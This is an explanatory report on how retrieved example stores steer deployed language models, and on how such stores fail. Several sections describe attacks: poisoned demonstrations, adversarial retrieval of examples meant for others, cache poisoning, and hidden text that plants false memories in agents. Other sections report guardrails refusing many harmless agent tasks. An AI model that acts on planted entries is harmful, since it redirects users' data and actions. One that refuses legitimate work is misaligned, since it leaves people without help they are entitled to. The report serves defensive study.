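# Can retrieved examples be trusted to steer a deployed AI model safely?

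## What a store of examples is and how it steers a model

A demonstration store is a collection of example requests, each paired with a response for an AI model to imitate. When a new request arrives, software finds the stored examples most similar to it and gives them to the model along with the request, and the model tends to respond in the same way. Operators, the companies and teams that run AI models for their own users, use these stores to get tasks done correctly and to keep the model within their rules. Google and Amazon both offer the storage and lookup software as a cloud service.

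The models discussed here are large language models, neural networks that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. What a model writes depends partly on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. It also depends on the prompt, the text the model receives with each request, which can include instructions, documents, the conversation so far and examples. A demonstration store changes the prompt but not the weights.

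### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

A demonstration, or "shot", is an example of an input with the response to imitate, placed in the prompt. In-context learning is a model's adapting its behavior to such examples with no change to its weights. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, write each demonstration as a pair (q, a), a query and its answer, and the prompt as a sequence:

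q₁ a₁ q₂ a₂ … qₖ aₖ q*

The last query, q*, is new and has no answer yet. A model that continues text will tend to give it the same kind of answer that followed every earlier query.

Luo and colleagues call the exact reasons this method works so well "still largely unclear". Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, notes that the researchers who tested it on OpenAI's GPT-3 left open whether the examples taught the model a new task or helped it recognize one from its training. An operator therefore cannot predict from theory how strongly an example will steer a given model, and has to test it.

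Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, as Türkoğlu explains, the model learns to produce responses that people have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights so that it favors answers the second model scores highly. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model less likely to cause harm. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes a form that trains only on demonstrations of refusal and examples filtered by category of harm.

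The same written example can be used in training or placed in the prompt. Training on it changes the model's weights, which the model uses in every later conversation. In the prompt, it affects only the current response, unless the software retrieves it again for a later request. An override occurs when behavior shown in the prompt displaces behavior learned in training. It can help, as when a good example corrects a bad behavior learned in training, or it can undo a refusal that the developer trained into the model on purpose.

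### One request, from writing to response

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers. To stop strangers from redirecting parcels, the shop lets nobody change a delivery address before confirming a code sent to the phone number on the account. A customer types, "I moved last week. Can you send my parcel to my new flat instead?"

The first stage, writing the example, happened months earlier, when a support manager noticed the model changing an address without asking for the code. The manager wrote the reply it should have given and uploaded it with the request as a pair. Google Cloud's *Example Store overview*, the documentation for a commercial demonstration store, recommends that operators write an example of the correct behavior when the model goes wrong, as the manager did, and save the model's response as an example when it responds as expected.

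The store then saves each entry with a search key, the text that later requests will be compared against. In Google Cloud's *Example Store with Gemini quickstart*, the key is the user's original question. The response plays no part in the search, so an entry with an innocent question and a terrible response would match just as well as one with a good response. A careful operator also stores each entry's provenance, the record of who or what wrote it, when, and from which source.

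When the customer's message arrives, the retriever goes to work. This is the component that ranks stored entries against the current request and returns the top k. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) puts the operation in one line:

C = TopK s(x_q, x_i)

Here x_q is the new request, x_i is the request in a stored entry, s is a function that scores the pair, and C is the set of k entries with the highest scores. The choice of s determines how the entries are ranked, and therefore which ones are retrieved.

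Keyword retrieval scores two texts by the words they share. The standard method, BM25, gives more weight to words that are rare in the store, adds less for each repeat, and corrects for length so that long entries don't rank higher just because they contain more words. It is simple and often effective, but it can miss meaning. Suppose the manager's entry begins, "Please change the delivery address on my order." The only word it shares with the customer's message is "my", which adds almost nothing to the score. Another entry, "Can you send a new charger instead of a refund?", shares five words with the message and would rank higher, although it has nothing to do with addresses.

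Embedding retrieval gets around this. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The retriever then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The embeddings for moving to a new flat and changing a delivery address should be close together, so the search finds the manager's entry. Luo and colleagues say embeddings catch synonyms and related topics but may require more computation. Both methods measure similarity, and *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* cautions that similarity may not reflect how useful a demonstration is. For example, requests to redirect a parcel before and after it leaves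 the warehouse look nearly identical but may need different responses.

The number k sets how many demonstrations reach the model. With k = 1, a bad match is the only demonstration the model gets. A larger k dilutes a bad match but lengthens the prompt and lets in weaker matches. The simplest retrievers score each entry independently, so the top k can all be the same example in slightly different words.

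Next, software assembles the prompt. Google Cloud's template announces that examples of user queries and model responses follow, lists them, and ends by telling the model to try to follow them. The shop does much the same with k = 3. Its prompt opens with the instruction "Respond to the last request in the manner of the examples" and continues, from top to bottom, like this:

| Part of the prompt | Request | Response |
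|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Please change the delivery address on my order. | I can change it once you confirm the code I have just sent to the phone number on your account. |
| Example 2 | My parcel left the warehouse yesterday. Can it still go somewhere else? | I can't change the address after dispatch, but the courier can hold the parcel at a collection point. |
| Example 3 | What address do you have for my sister's order? | I can share an address only with the account holder. Your sister can see hers by signing in. |
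| New request | I moved last week. Can you send my parcel to my new flat instead? | *(empty)* |

In the last stage, generating, the model fills the empty space. If the steering works, it offers to change the address once the customer confirms a code. The prompt doesn't state the shop's rule, so the model has to infer it from the first example, and it may fail to. Google Cloud describes the approach as "showing not telling", though an operator can also state the rule in the prompt.

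### Three kinds of store, and how they differ from a library of documents

The same machinery is better known for its use in retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up documents, such as web pages or entries in a company database, and the model draws on them for facts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that the engineering overlaps heavily, including the vector indexes and semantic search. The difference is that the model should take facts from a retrieved document but treat a retrieved demonstration as an example of how to act.

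That difference is clearest in a store of curated safety examples. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) draws its examples from 42,000 conversations in an existing dataset, each containing an unsafe remark and a socially responsible response. When a user writes something sexist, the retriever looks for good responses to other sexist remarks. In the paper's tests, this made the model's replies safer. The retrieved conversations give the model a tone and a stance, which it can adopt without repeating their wording, whereas an encyclopedia article on sexism would give it claims to cite.

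A few-shot library for a task shows the model how to do routine work, such as filling in a form, labeling a complaint or calling a function (asking other software to do something and supplying the right inputs). One sample entry in Google Cloud's quickstart answers a question about the weather. It contains the function call, the returned data (38 degrees and partly cloudy in New York) and a closing sentence for the user. The model should copy the format of the call. If it told the next user that New York was at 38 degrees, it would be taking facts from a demonstration as if it were a document. Entries often come from labeled data for the task, but they can also come from related tasks or from model-generated answers that passed a filter.

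The third kind is a record of an agent's past successes, written by software. An agent is a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps. AWS's *Episodic memory strategy*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, describes a service that detects when an episode of work is complete, condenses it into a structured record and stores it. AWS advises operators to give the agent the steps of similar successful episodes, and lists customer support among the ideal uses. *REM* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, turns each completed run into a document with four phases: locating the problem, understanding it, fixing it and verifying the fix. Hu and colleagues use the term "case-based memory" for stores that keep such episodes with little processing.

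An agent's record is the most like a document collection, because it also contains facts about what happened. But someone outside the model usually maintains a document collection, whereas the entries in this store come from the agent's own work, and a new one can become available for retrieval before anyone has read it. The operator decides whose work goes in. AWS lets an operator keep each user's episodes separate or pool them, and in a pooled store one customer's conversation can affect the response to another customer.

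### Why operators like them

A store of examples appeals to operators mainly because they can change it quickly. If the shop discovers that its model gives discounts to anyone who mentions a manager, someone can write a correcting example the same morning. Google Cloud states that uploaded examples become available immediately, with no code change or redeployment. If the new example causes problems, the shop can delete it just as fast. Meade and colleagues contrast this with safety training and safety filters, which need more data and training for each newly found class of unsafe inputs. Many operators could not retrain the model anyway, because they rent it and have no access to its weights. The entries are also plain text, so an auditor can read the examples the model will be given.

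Deleting a bad episode may not remove its influence. The AWS service also generates "reflections", general lessons that it draws from several episodes at once, so an operator who deletes an episode should check whether its lesson survives elsewhere. A bad entry also takes effect as quickly as a good one. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post from a software-security organization, attributes both the usefulness and the vulnerability of agents to the way they carry stored context into later decisions.

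### Three ways an entry can mislead

A poisoned demonstration is an entry that an adversary has planted or altered to cause unwanted behavior when the retriever returns it. In the shop's store, one might show the assistant changing a customer's address without a code after she says she is in a hurry. It enters at the writing stage, or at the storing stage if an intruder edits an existing entry. If an agent records its own work, the adversary may not need access to the store, because an ordinary conversation with the agent can become an entry.

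Stale demonstrations were right when someone stored them but no longer fit current policy, tools or facts, and they can arise without an adversary. Suppose the shop stops texting codes because thieves have learned to hijack phone numbers, and asks customers to confirm in its app instead. Example 1 in the table would still show the texted code. This failure enters at the storing stage, because the entry stays the same when the rule changes.

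In adversarial selection, an adversary influences which entries the retriever returns, even if every entry is genuine. Suppose the store of examples also serves the shop's warehouse staff, who have already proved their identity and can redirect parcels without a code. A customer who words a request the way the staff do may get the staff's examples, and the model then follows a correct demonstration in the wrong situation. Because the attack happens during retrieval, checking the store for bad entries would not find it.

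These failures can look the same from the outside. In each case, the model follows its examples and the parcel goes to the wrong address. But they need very different repairs. The shop has to remove a poisoned entry and close the route by which it got in. A stale entry needs rewriting. To guard against adversarial selection, the shop would have to change what the retriever may return to whom, perhaps by giving the staff a separate store of examples.

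### What it takes to trust a store

Whether a demonstration store can be trusted depends on how the entries, the retriever, the prompt and the model behave together. For safety purposes, a store can be trusted if the model stays within the operator's policy on ordinary requests, when attacked by a specified adversary, and after the store changes.

The condition about ordinary requests is close to what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls reliability, which is consistently performing the intended function under the conditions for which the system was designed. For the shop, this means the model asks for confirmation however the customer phrases the request.

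Their definition of robustness also covers deliberate attempts to make a system act harmfully, but a claim that a system is "safe against attack" is vague unless it specifies the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A store may withstand a customer who can only type messages but fail against a contractor with permission to upload examples.

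The condition about change is needed because a test result applies only to the store as it was on the day of the test. If the shop adds forty harmless entries for a holiday sale, they can take places in the prompt from older entries, since the prompt holds only k examples. If they displace the example about confirming an address, the shop loses that protection even though nobody has changed the entry.

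## Choosing which examples to retrieve

In 2023, Meade and colleagues ran the first large test of retrieved safety examples. They found that almost any safe examples make a model's replies safer, and that examples similar to the request usually help more. The test covered three families of open models, OPT, LLaMA and Vicuna, all weak by today's standards. The researchers picked examples from their 42,000 stored conversations at random, by BM25 keyword matching, or by comparing embeddings. The unsafe inputs came from the same dataset as the stored conversations and from DiaSafety, a separate collection of remarks that tend to draw unsafe replies from chatbots.

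On inputs from the same dataset as the stored examples, the share of replies that a safety classifier rated as safe rose with the number of examples for every model size and retriever. Both BM25 and embeddings beat random selection. The DiaSafety results were noisier. With ten examples chosen by embedding, the share of safe replies from OPT-6.7B (a model with 6.7 billion weights) rose from 58% to 78%, but BM25 no longer clearly beat random selection. Meade and colleagues suggest that a single remark may have given the retriever too little information. DiaSafety is probably the better guide for an operator, because people write examples for problems they have already seen, and the next bad request may look different.

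Human judges also preferred the steered replies. They compared OPT-30B's replies with and without ten retrieved examples on 150 inputs from each dataset. On the store's own dataset, they found the steered reply more prosocial, meaning more socially responsible, 71% of the time and the plain reply 9% of the time, with the rest ties. On DiaSafety, the figures were 57% and 14%. The judges more often found the plain replies more engaging on the first dataset (46% to 35%), but on DiaSafety they more often chose the steered replies as more engaging.

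Two further results suggest that the models were copying a tone. When Meade and colleagues shuffled the safe replies among the retrieved examples, so that many followed the wrong remark, the model's replies were just as safe. A store of only ten conversations also reduced toxicity substantially. These results are encouraging for an operator who wants politeness, but less so for the online shop, whose model needs the right example in its prompt to learn a rule like asking for a code before changing an address.

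### Guardrails that look up past cases

Much of the later work retrieves cases to help a guardrail judge a request, instead of giving the model a reply to imitate. A guardrail is a separate check that can block a request or an agent's planned action. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an early version at Meta, finds labeled examples similar to a piece of content and gives them to a model that classifies the content. Class-RAG performed better as its library of examples grew. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), the guardrail looks up a similar past case at each stage of a research agent's work, and becomes more cautious if that case was high-risk or hard to classify. In *AIR* (2026), the agent writes a general rule against a behavior after something goes wrong, and software checks later plans against that rule before any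 tool runs.

A guardrail that relies on a library of past attacks predictably starts refusing harmless requests that resemble them. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by including in every entry both a description of when to block a request and a description of a harmless request that looks similar. For example, an entry about persuasive requests for weapons has the guardrail block requests for operational detail framed as fiction or research, but allow brainstorming about defensive safety protocols. The entries describe the attacker's strategy more than the topic, so that one entry can cover the same trick on many subjects.

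They tested this on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful tasks for tool-using agents and 176 harmless counterparts. They disguised the harmful tasks with six published attack methods. The table shows results for two of these methods, one that uses persuasion and one that scrambles characters. GuardAgent and AGrail are earlier guardrails that also keep a memory.

| Guardrail | Persuasion: harmful tasks let through | Persuasion: harmless tasks refused | Scrambling: harmful tasks let through | Scrambling: harmless tasks refused |
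|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GuardAgent | 36% | 52% | 19% | 53% |
| AGrail | 56% | 29% | 27% | 32% |
| Membrane | 53% | 14% | 1% | 12% |

Membrane stopped nearly all of the scrambled requests, but it let through more than half of the harmful tasks that used persuasion. GuardAgent stopped more of those tasks, but only by refusing half of the legitimate work. Both the guardrail and the agent ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so a stronger judge might do better with the same cases.

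Adding cases during use helped the guardrail block more attacks but also made it refuse more harmless tasks. When Choi and colleagues left persuasion attacks out of the initial memory, the guardrail let 74% of them through. After it had learned from a live stream of such attacks, it let 35% through, but its refusal rate on harmless tasks had risen from 5% to 17%.

*Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) found that, in models that handle images as well as text, short lessons drawn from past safety cases transferred better to new cases than the raw questions and answers did. Cases may also be easier to apply than long rulebooks, though the evidence is thin. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) shows a small Llama model failing to refuse a harmful request after reasoning over a detailed safety code, then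 refusing it when given simple rules and illustrative cases. That is a single request, and the model also refused it with no safety reasoning.

### Similarity, diversity, order and number

The simplest policy is to retrieve the k most similar entries, but this can return several versions of the same example. Yu, He and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* when they added altered copies of examples to a store. Most of the retrieved examples were versions of the same original, which made the model less accurate and easier to mislead. They fixed this by allowing only one version of each example into a prompt.

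A more general remedy is to reward diversity. A common method, maximal marginal relevance, picks entries one at a time and gives each remaining candidate this score:

λ s(x_q, x_i) − (1 − λ) max s(x_i, x_j)

As before, s measures similarity, x_q is the new request and x_i is the request in the candidate entry. The maximum is taken over the entries x_j that the retriever has already picked, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that weights similarity to the request. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the shop's retriever has already picked its best match. A reworded copy of that match has similarity 0.89 to the request and 0.98 to the match, so it scores 0.7 × 0.89 − 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.33. A different example, with similarity 0.80 to the request and 0.60 to the match, scores 0.38, so the retriever picks it instead.

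The penalty can also remove an example the model needs, such as one of the shop's near-identical examples about redirecting a parcel before and after dispatch.

Diversity matters in the responses as well. If every retrieved safety example ends in a refusal, a model may simply learn to refuse. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that guards against this by always pairing one harmless request that gets a helpful answer with one harmful request that gets a refusal. Choi and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the paired conditions from Membrane's entries. Refusals of harmless agent tasks rose from 6% to 21%, although the share of harmful tasks the guardrail let through also fell, from 26% to 19%.

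It is harder to give advice about order. Luo and colleagues cite work showing that reordering the same examples raised a model's performance from near random to the best then known, and other work showing that models favored answers that appeared late in the prompt. They add that models seem less sensitive to order when the examples are retrieved, and Meade and colleagues saw little difference between three orderings. The effect also varies by model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) put misleading examples in different parts of a 32-example prompt. When 28 of the examples were misleading, Llama-2-7B did worst if they came last, just before the request, while Llama-3.1-8B did worst if they came first. An operator who finds a good order should therefore check it again after switching models.

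Retrieving more examples brings diminishing returns, according to Luo and colleagues, and makes it more likely that some of them don't belong. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured how often an embedding retriever returned a planted memory for requests unrelated to the attacker's goal. In one set of tests, it did so 34% to 44% of the time when retrieving 15 memories, but only 3% to 6% when retrieving 5. The stores held just 40 to 60 memories, so 15 random picks would have included the planted one 25% to 38% of the time, which means that the retriever was no better than chance at keeping it out when retrieving 15.

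Learned retrievers select examples by predicting which will help the model, rather than by general similarity. Developers typically take a request with a known answer, place one candidate example in the prompt, and record the probability the model assigns to the right answer. They repeat this for many candidates and train the retriever to rank the helpful ones higher. This scoring takes many model calls. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of choosing the best sets of examples for a task, and cuts the number of calls by 87% by testing only the most promising sets. *D.Va* (2025) adds a step that validates examples before using them, and reports better results than earlier retrieval methods on GPT2-XL and Llama 3 models.

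Such a retriever is only as safe as the answers it learns from. If the shop scored examples by whether the customer got the new address, the training would favor an example in which the assistant skips the code.

### When the words match and the intent does not

All of these methods assume that similar-looking requests deserve the same treatment. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), which presents a guardrail for agents' actions, collects cases where that is false. An engineer and a thief use the same command to read a stored password, and a program that reports routine usage data sends it out in much the same way as one that leaks secrets. The cases differ in purpose, destination or content.

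Yang gave each new action the verdict on the most similar past action, and about 58% of these verdicts were right. Trusting only the closest matches didn't help, because the method was unreliable at every level of similarity. Past cases were more useful as evidence for a judge model that reasoned about the new action. They raised its accuracy from about 70% to 84%, but only if the memory was limited to cases on which two judge models agreed. When the judge stored its own verdicts instead, the gain was 2 points. Yang measured these results on curated sets of actions, not live traffic.

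A stricter similarity threshold does not reliably keep out unsuitable examples, and an experiment in *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) helps to explain why. It adapts a psychology test in which people study a list of related words, such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream". About 55% of the time, they falsely remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. The researchers ran 24 such lists through an embedding model and set the threshold high enough to reject every unrelated word. Related words that had been left off the lists, like "sleep", still passed as matches 58% of the time. By the same mechanism, an embedding retriever will find close matches for a request even if the store has no example of the right response.

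One fix is to filter the entries after retrieving them. Membrane retrieves more entries than it needs, then has a model read each one and discard those that share words with the request but don't apply to it. When Choi and colleagues removed this step, the share of harmful tasks that got through rose from 26% to 29% on AgentHarm and from 9% to 13% on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests to chatbots. The benefit is modest, given that this step produces 84% of the text the guardrail generates.

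Another approach changes the embeddings. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) deals with attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. It trains an embedding model to place questions that serve the same hidden task close together, even when their wording and subject differ. The training needs examples with known intents, which most operators would have to collect.

Neither repair can detect intent that the text doesn't reveal. A thief can send the shop exactly the same message as the real customer, and no retriever can distinguish the two, so the shop needs the code.

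### Adversarial selection

In most stores the user's message is also the search query, so anyone who can send a message has some control over which examples the model sees. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far wording can mislead an embedding model. The team studied semantic caches, which save past requests with their responses and, when a similar request arrives, return the saved response without running the model. They wrote requests that embedding models rated as similar to a chosen target but people would not. Without knowing the embedding model, they reached an average similarity of 0.87, above the 0.8 at which a widely used open-source cache accepts a match. Their attacks succeeded 82% to 89% of the time on the caching services of AWS, Azure and Alibaba.

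Those attacks also planted an entry, which controls on what enters the store could address. But embedding models' similarity scores differ from people's judgments even when every entry is genuine, so a determined user could probably reach examples meant for someone else. A demonstration store has one advantage over a cache, because the model still processes the request and may detect that the examples don't fit it. Wu and colleagues found existing filters for adversarial text ineffective against their attack. Their own filter did better, though they don't consider the problem solved.

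Genuine entries can make a model less cautious about harmful requests, even without clever wording. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) studied assistants that retrieve memories about their user. In Qwen3-8B, the representations of harmful requests normally sat close together, but they moved toward those of harmless requests when the prompt included the user's memories. These memories were background information, not demonstrations, but a demonstration store could have the same effect. The model may treat a dangerous question as routine work if the examples around it show staff helping qualified colleagues.

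The most dependable defenses don't rely on the text of the request. The shop can use the signed-in account to determine which entries a user is eligible to see, and rank only those, so that no phrasing brings up the warehouse examples for a customer. It can also include the example about confirming an address in every prompt, whatever the ranking, though this takes up one of the k places. Both measures require someone to decide in advance which examples are sensitive and which are essential. For everything else the operator depends on the retriever, and *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet characterized well how the current generation of retrievers handles varied queries.

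### Small changes to requests and examples

Research on altered text began with models that are now old, so its numbers may not apply to current models. A 2024 study by Yu and colleagues used six text-classification datasets, mostly with Llama-2-7B and eight examples per prompt, and measured the share of the model's normal accuracy that each attack removed. Retrieval made the model somewhat more robust to altered requests. Deliberately chosen typos and synonyms removed 59% of its accuracy with randomly drawn examples and 54% with the best retriever.

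When the attack altered the examples instead, Yu and colleagues got mixed results for retrieval. Altering the text of the examples reduced accuracy by 24% with random examples and by 28% to 31% with retrieved ones. Swapping the labels reduced accuracy by around 90% with both, and in a variant of the label swap, retrieved examples did slightly better than random ones. Yu and colleagues concluded that models rely too heavily on retrieved examples, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Replacing half of the store with unrelated examples did little damage, reducing the retrieval methods' accuracy by only 5% to 6%.

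In the same study, the team also used altered text as a defense. They added altered copies of examples to the store so that a request with typos or odd synonyms would match a similarly altered example. On one dataset, with BM25, this cut the accuracy lost to altered requests from 74% to 63%.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* that an attacker could lower a model's accuracy without changing any labels. They replaced a few words or characters in the examples, or added a few at the end, and chose the edits that most disturbed an open model's internal state. The altered examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 10%. This experiment drew its examples at random, so it didn't test whether a retriever would have picked the altered ones.

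Qiu and colleagues provide a more recent test, though not an exact replication. They edited examples but kept each one correct. In a task that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, they would change "I can say … this film is wonderful" to "I can't say … this film is wonderful" and update the label to match. A human reviewer would approve every entry. Yet with all 32 examples edited, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98% to 66%. The model probably picked up the pattern of reversal from the examples and applied it where it didn't belong. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the examples with irrelevant facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", accuracy fell only mildly.

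The damage depended heavily on the model and on how many examples were edited. With half of the examples edited, Llama-3.1-8B lost only about one point. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed even with all of them edited. On a set of hard logic problems with distracting facts in the examples, Qwen3.5-27B slipped from 87.1% to 86.6%. An operator with a large recent model has less to fear from this effect than the 2024 studies would suggest, but many operators use small models to save money. They need to check both that each entry is correct and that the entries retrieved together resemble the requests the model will get.

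Edits of this size can also change which examples are selected. Qiu and colleagues compared keyword rankings before and after their edits and found that the top eight overlapped by 82% to 93%, so on average about one example in eight was different.

### Counting bad entries by topic

Operators may take comfort in the size of a store. Twenty bad entries among 10,000 sounds negligible, and for a random draw it nearly is. If a store holds N entries, b of them bad, the chance that a random draw of k includes at least one bad entry is

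P = 1 − C(N − b, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With N = 10,000, b = 20 and k = 8, P is about 1.6%.

But a retriever draws only from the entries near the request. Suppose all 20 bad entries concern address changes, and the store has only 40 entries on that topic. For a customer who asks about an address, N is 40, and a draw of eight will include at least one bad entry 99.8% of the time. On average, four of the eight will be bad.

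| Entries the retriever draws from | Bad entries | Chance of at least one, k = 3 | Chance of at least one, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (whole store) | 20 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 40 (one topic) | 20 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 40 (one topic) | 2 | 15% | 36% |

As the last row shows, two bad entries on a small topic are more dangerous to the customers who ask about it than twenty spread across the example store. The shop would create the situation in the middle row without any attacker if it changed how customers confirm an address but updated only half of its examples.

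The calculation assumes a random draw within the topic, but a real retriever ranks entries. An attacker who guesses how customers will phrase a request can write entries that rank near the top, which makes the odds worse than in the table. In one set of tests in *Hidden in Memory*, a model that chose which memories to use picked the planted one 90% to 95% of the time when the request was close to the attacker's goal. Stale entries might rank higher or lower than their replacements, depending on the wording. Even if a bad example reaches the prompt, the model may still follow the good ones beside it.

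A retriever can rank entries partly by provenance. Choi and colleagues multiplied each entry's similarity by a weight, and when they set the weight to 0.1 for unvetted entries, the planted ones stopped appearing altogether. The same weight would hold back a genuine correction until someone had reviewed it, so the shop would lose some of the speed that makes an example store attractive. An audit is more likely to find bad entries if it samples by topic. A reviewer who reads the 40 entries on address changes will see all 20 bad ones, while reading 100 random entries from the store of 10,000 gives only about an 18% chance of seeing any of them.

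## Controlling what enters the store

An audit finds bad entries that are already in the store. To keep new ones out, an operator has to know every way an entry can get written and who could influence it.

| Route | How it works | Who could influence the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Staff curation | An employee writes or approves an example | Anyone who can upload, anyone who steals a login, and customers whose messages staff copy |
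| User feedback | Software saves replies that customers rate highly, or saves their corrections | Any customer, including one person with many accounts |
| Automatic logging | Software saves an agent's runs if they appear to have succeeded | The user who set the task, and the author of anything the agent read while doing it |
| Summaries of outside documents | An agent condenses what it has read and keeps the summary | The author of any of those documents |

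An attacker can use feedback to get a bad example into the store without any technical skill. If the shop's assistant skips the confirmation code and the customer rates the reply five stars, software that saves highly rated replies will store an example of what the shop wants to avoid.

Automatic logging and summaries let people who never talk to the agent affect what it stores. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, that automatically select what to remember. HERMES can turn a completed task, a recovery from an error or a user's correction into a written procedure for later use. The attacker could not edit the memory or pose as the user, but often succeeded just by putting text where the agent would read it, such as a web page or an email. Agents also summarize long sessions to save space, and a claim that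 appears in several documents is more likely to survive the summary because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance.

### Insertion, retrieval and use

A planted entry does harm only if it gets into the store, the retriever returns it and the model acts on it. The chance of all three is

P(harm) = P(inserted) × P(retrieved, if inserted) × P(used, if retrieved)

*Hidden in Memory* measured each stage. The researchers hid text in documents that assistants read for a user, trying to make the assistants store a false memory about that user, such as that they always want exported files uploaded to a certain address. The table gives the results for agent tasks related to the attacker's goal, with a small language model choosing which memories to retrieve.

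| Model | Inserted | Retrieved, if inserted | Used, if retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90% | 86% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 99% | 83% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 97% | 95% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 98% | 82% | 66% |

Any single column can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on every planted memory it retrieved, but only three of 100 attempts had planted one. On tasks unrelated to the attacker's goal, 79% of attempts against GPT-5.4 planted a memory, but only 3% led to harm.

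Three memories are too few to judge how Sonnet 4.6 behaves after an insertion, so the researchers also tested the later stages separately, with the same number of planted memories for every model. The retrieving model returned 94% to 98% of the planted memories for related agent tasks and 13% to 18% for distant ones. Once they had the memory, the agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of related tasks and 6% to 17% of distant ones. (The paper's introduction mislabels the 60% to 89% as a retrieval rate.)

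The low retrieval on distant tasks depends on having a model choose the memories. An embedding retriever returned planted memories about agent actions for 98% to 99% of distant tasks, even when retrieving only five memories, though it had been far more selective with planted opinions and preferences. The researchers suggest that agents' requests and the planted instructions about agents' work are close in meaning whatever the task. At most 5% of attempts on distant tasks led to harm when the model chose the memories, compared with an estimated rate of up to 28% with the embedding retriever.

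Planted memories meant to change what an assistant says, such as which brand it recommends, had an end-to-end rate of 41% to 74% in related conversations and at most 1% in distant ones.

All these planted entries were preferences or facts about a user. A memory that the user always wants files uploaded somewhere works as an instruction, while a demonstration only shows another request being handled that way, and the model would have to copy it. Planted demonstrations therefore may not be used at the same rates. Retrieval could differ too, because a demonstration store usually searches on the stored request, so an attacker would have to control that request.

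### Why storing the poison is only the start

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens to the same kind of poison in five memory systems. The benchmark has 155 task sequences in four areas: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. Each task is a separate session, and the agent carries its memory from one to the next. The attacker adds text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and does nothing more. The main comparison used 93 sequences that each stay within one area.

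The measures are easy to confuse. *Insertion success* is the share of runs in which the memory holds the poison after that session, whole, reworded or in part. *Retrieval success* is the share of all later tasks for which the memory returns any of it. *Task-level behavioral reach* is the share of all later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and *behavioral reach* is the share of runs in which this happens at least once. These are the results for GPT-5.6-Luna with simple, unoptimized poison:

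| Memory system | What it stores | Insertion success | Retrieval success | Followed, if retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | A core memory, conversations and an archive | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
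| Graphiti | Episodes, and a graph of facts drawn from them | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |

Multiplying the retrieval success rate by the next column gives the share of later tasks affected. The product leaves out insertion success because the retrieval success rate already takes into account the runs in which insertion failed.

Four systems stored the poison nearly every time, yet the share of later tasks affected ranged from 8% to 21%. Since the agent followed retrieved poison about equally often in all four, the difference came from retrieval. A-MEM searches notes that contain much of the original session, and Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact to the poisoned episode behind it. Graphiti keeps the episode but returns only the short facts extracted from it. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the poison word for word but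 returned only facts that omitted it.

Attacks on Letta affected fewer runs than attacks on Graphiti but about twice as many tasks. Successful attacks on Letta tended to keep working, probably because Letta puts its core memory into every prompt.

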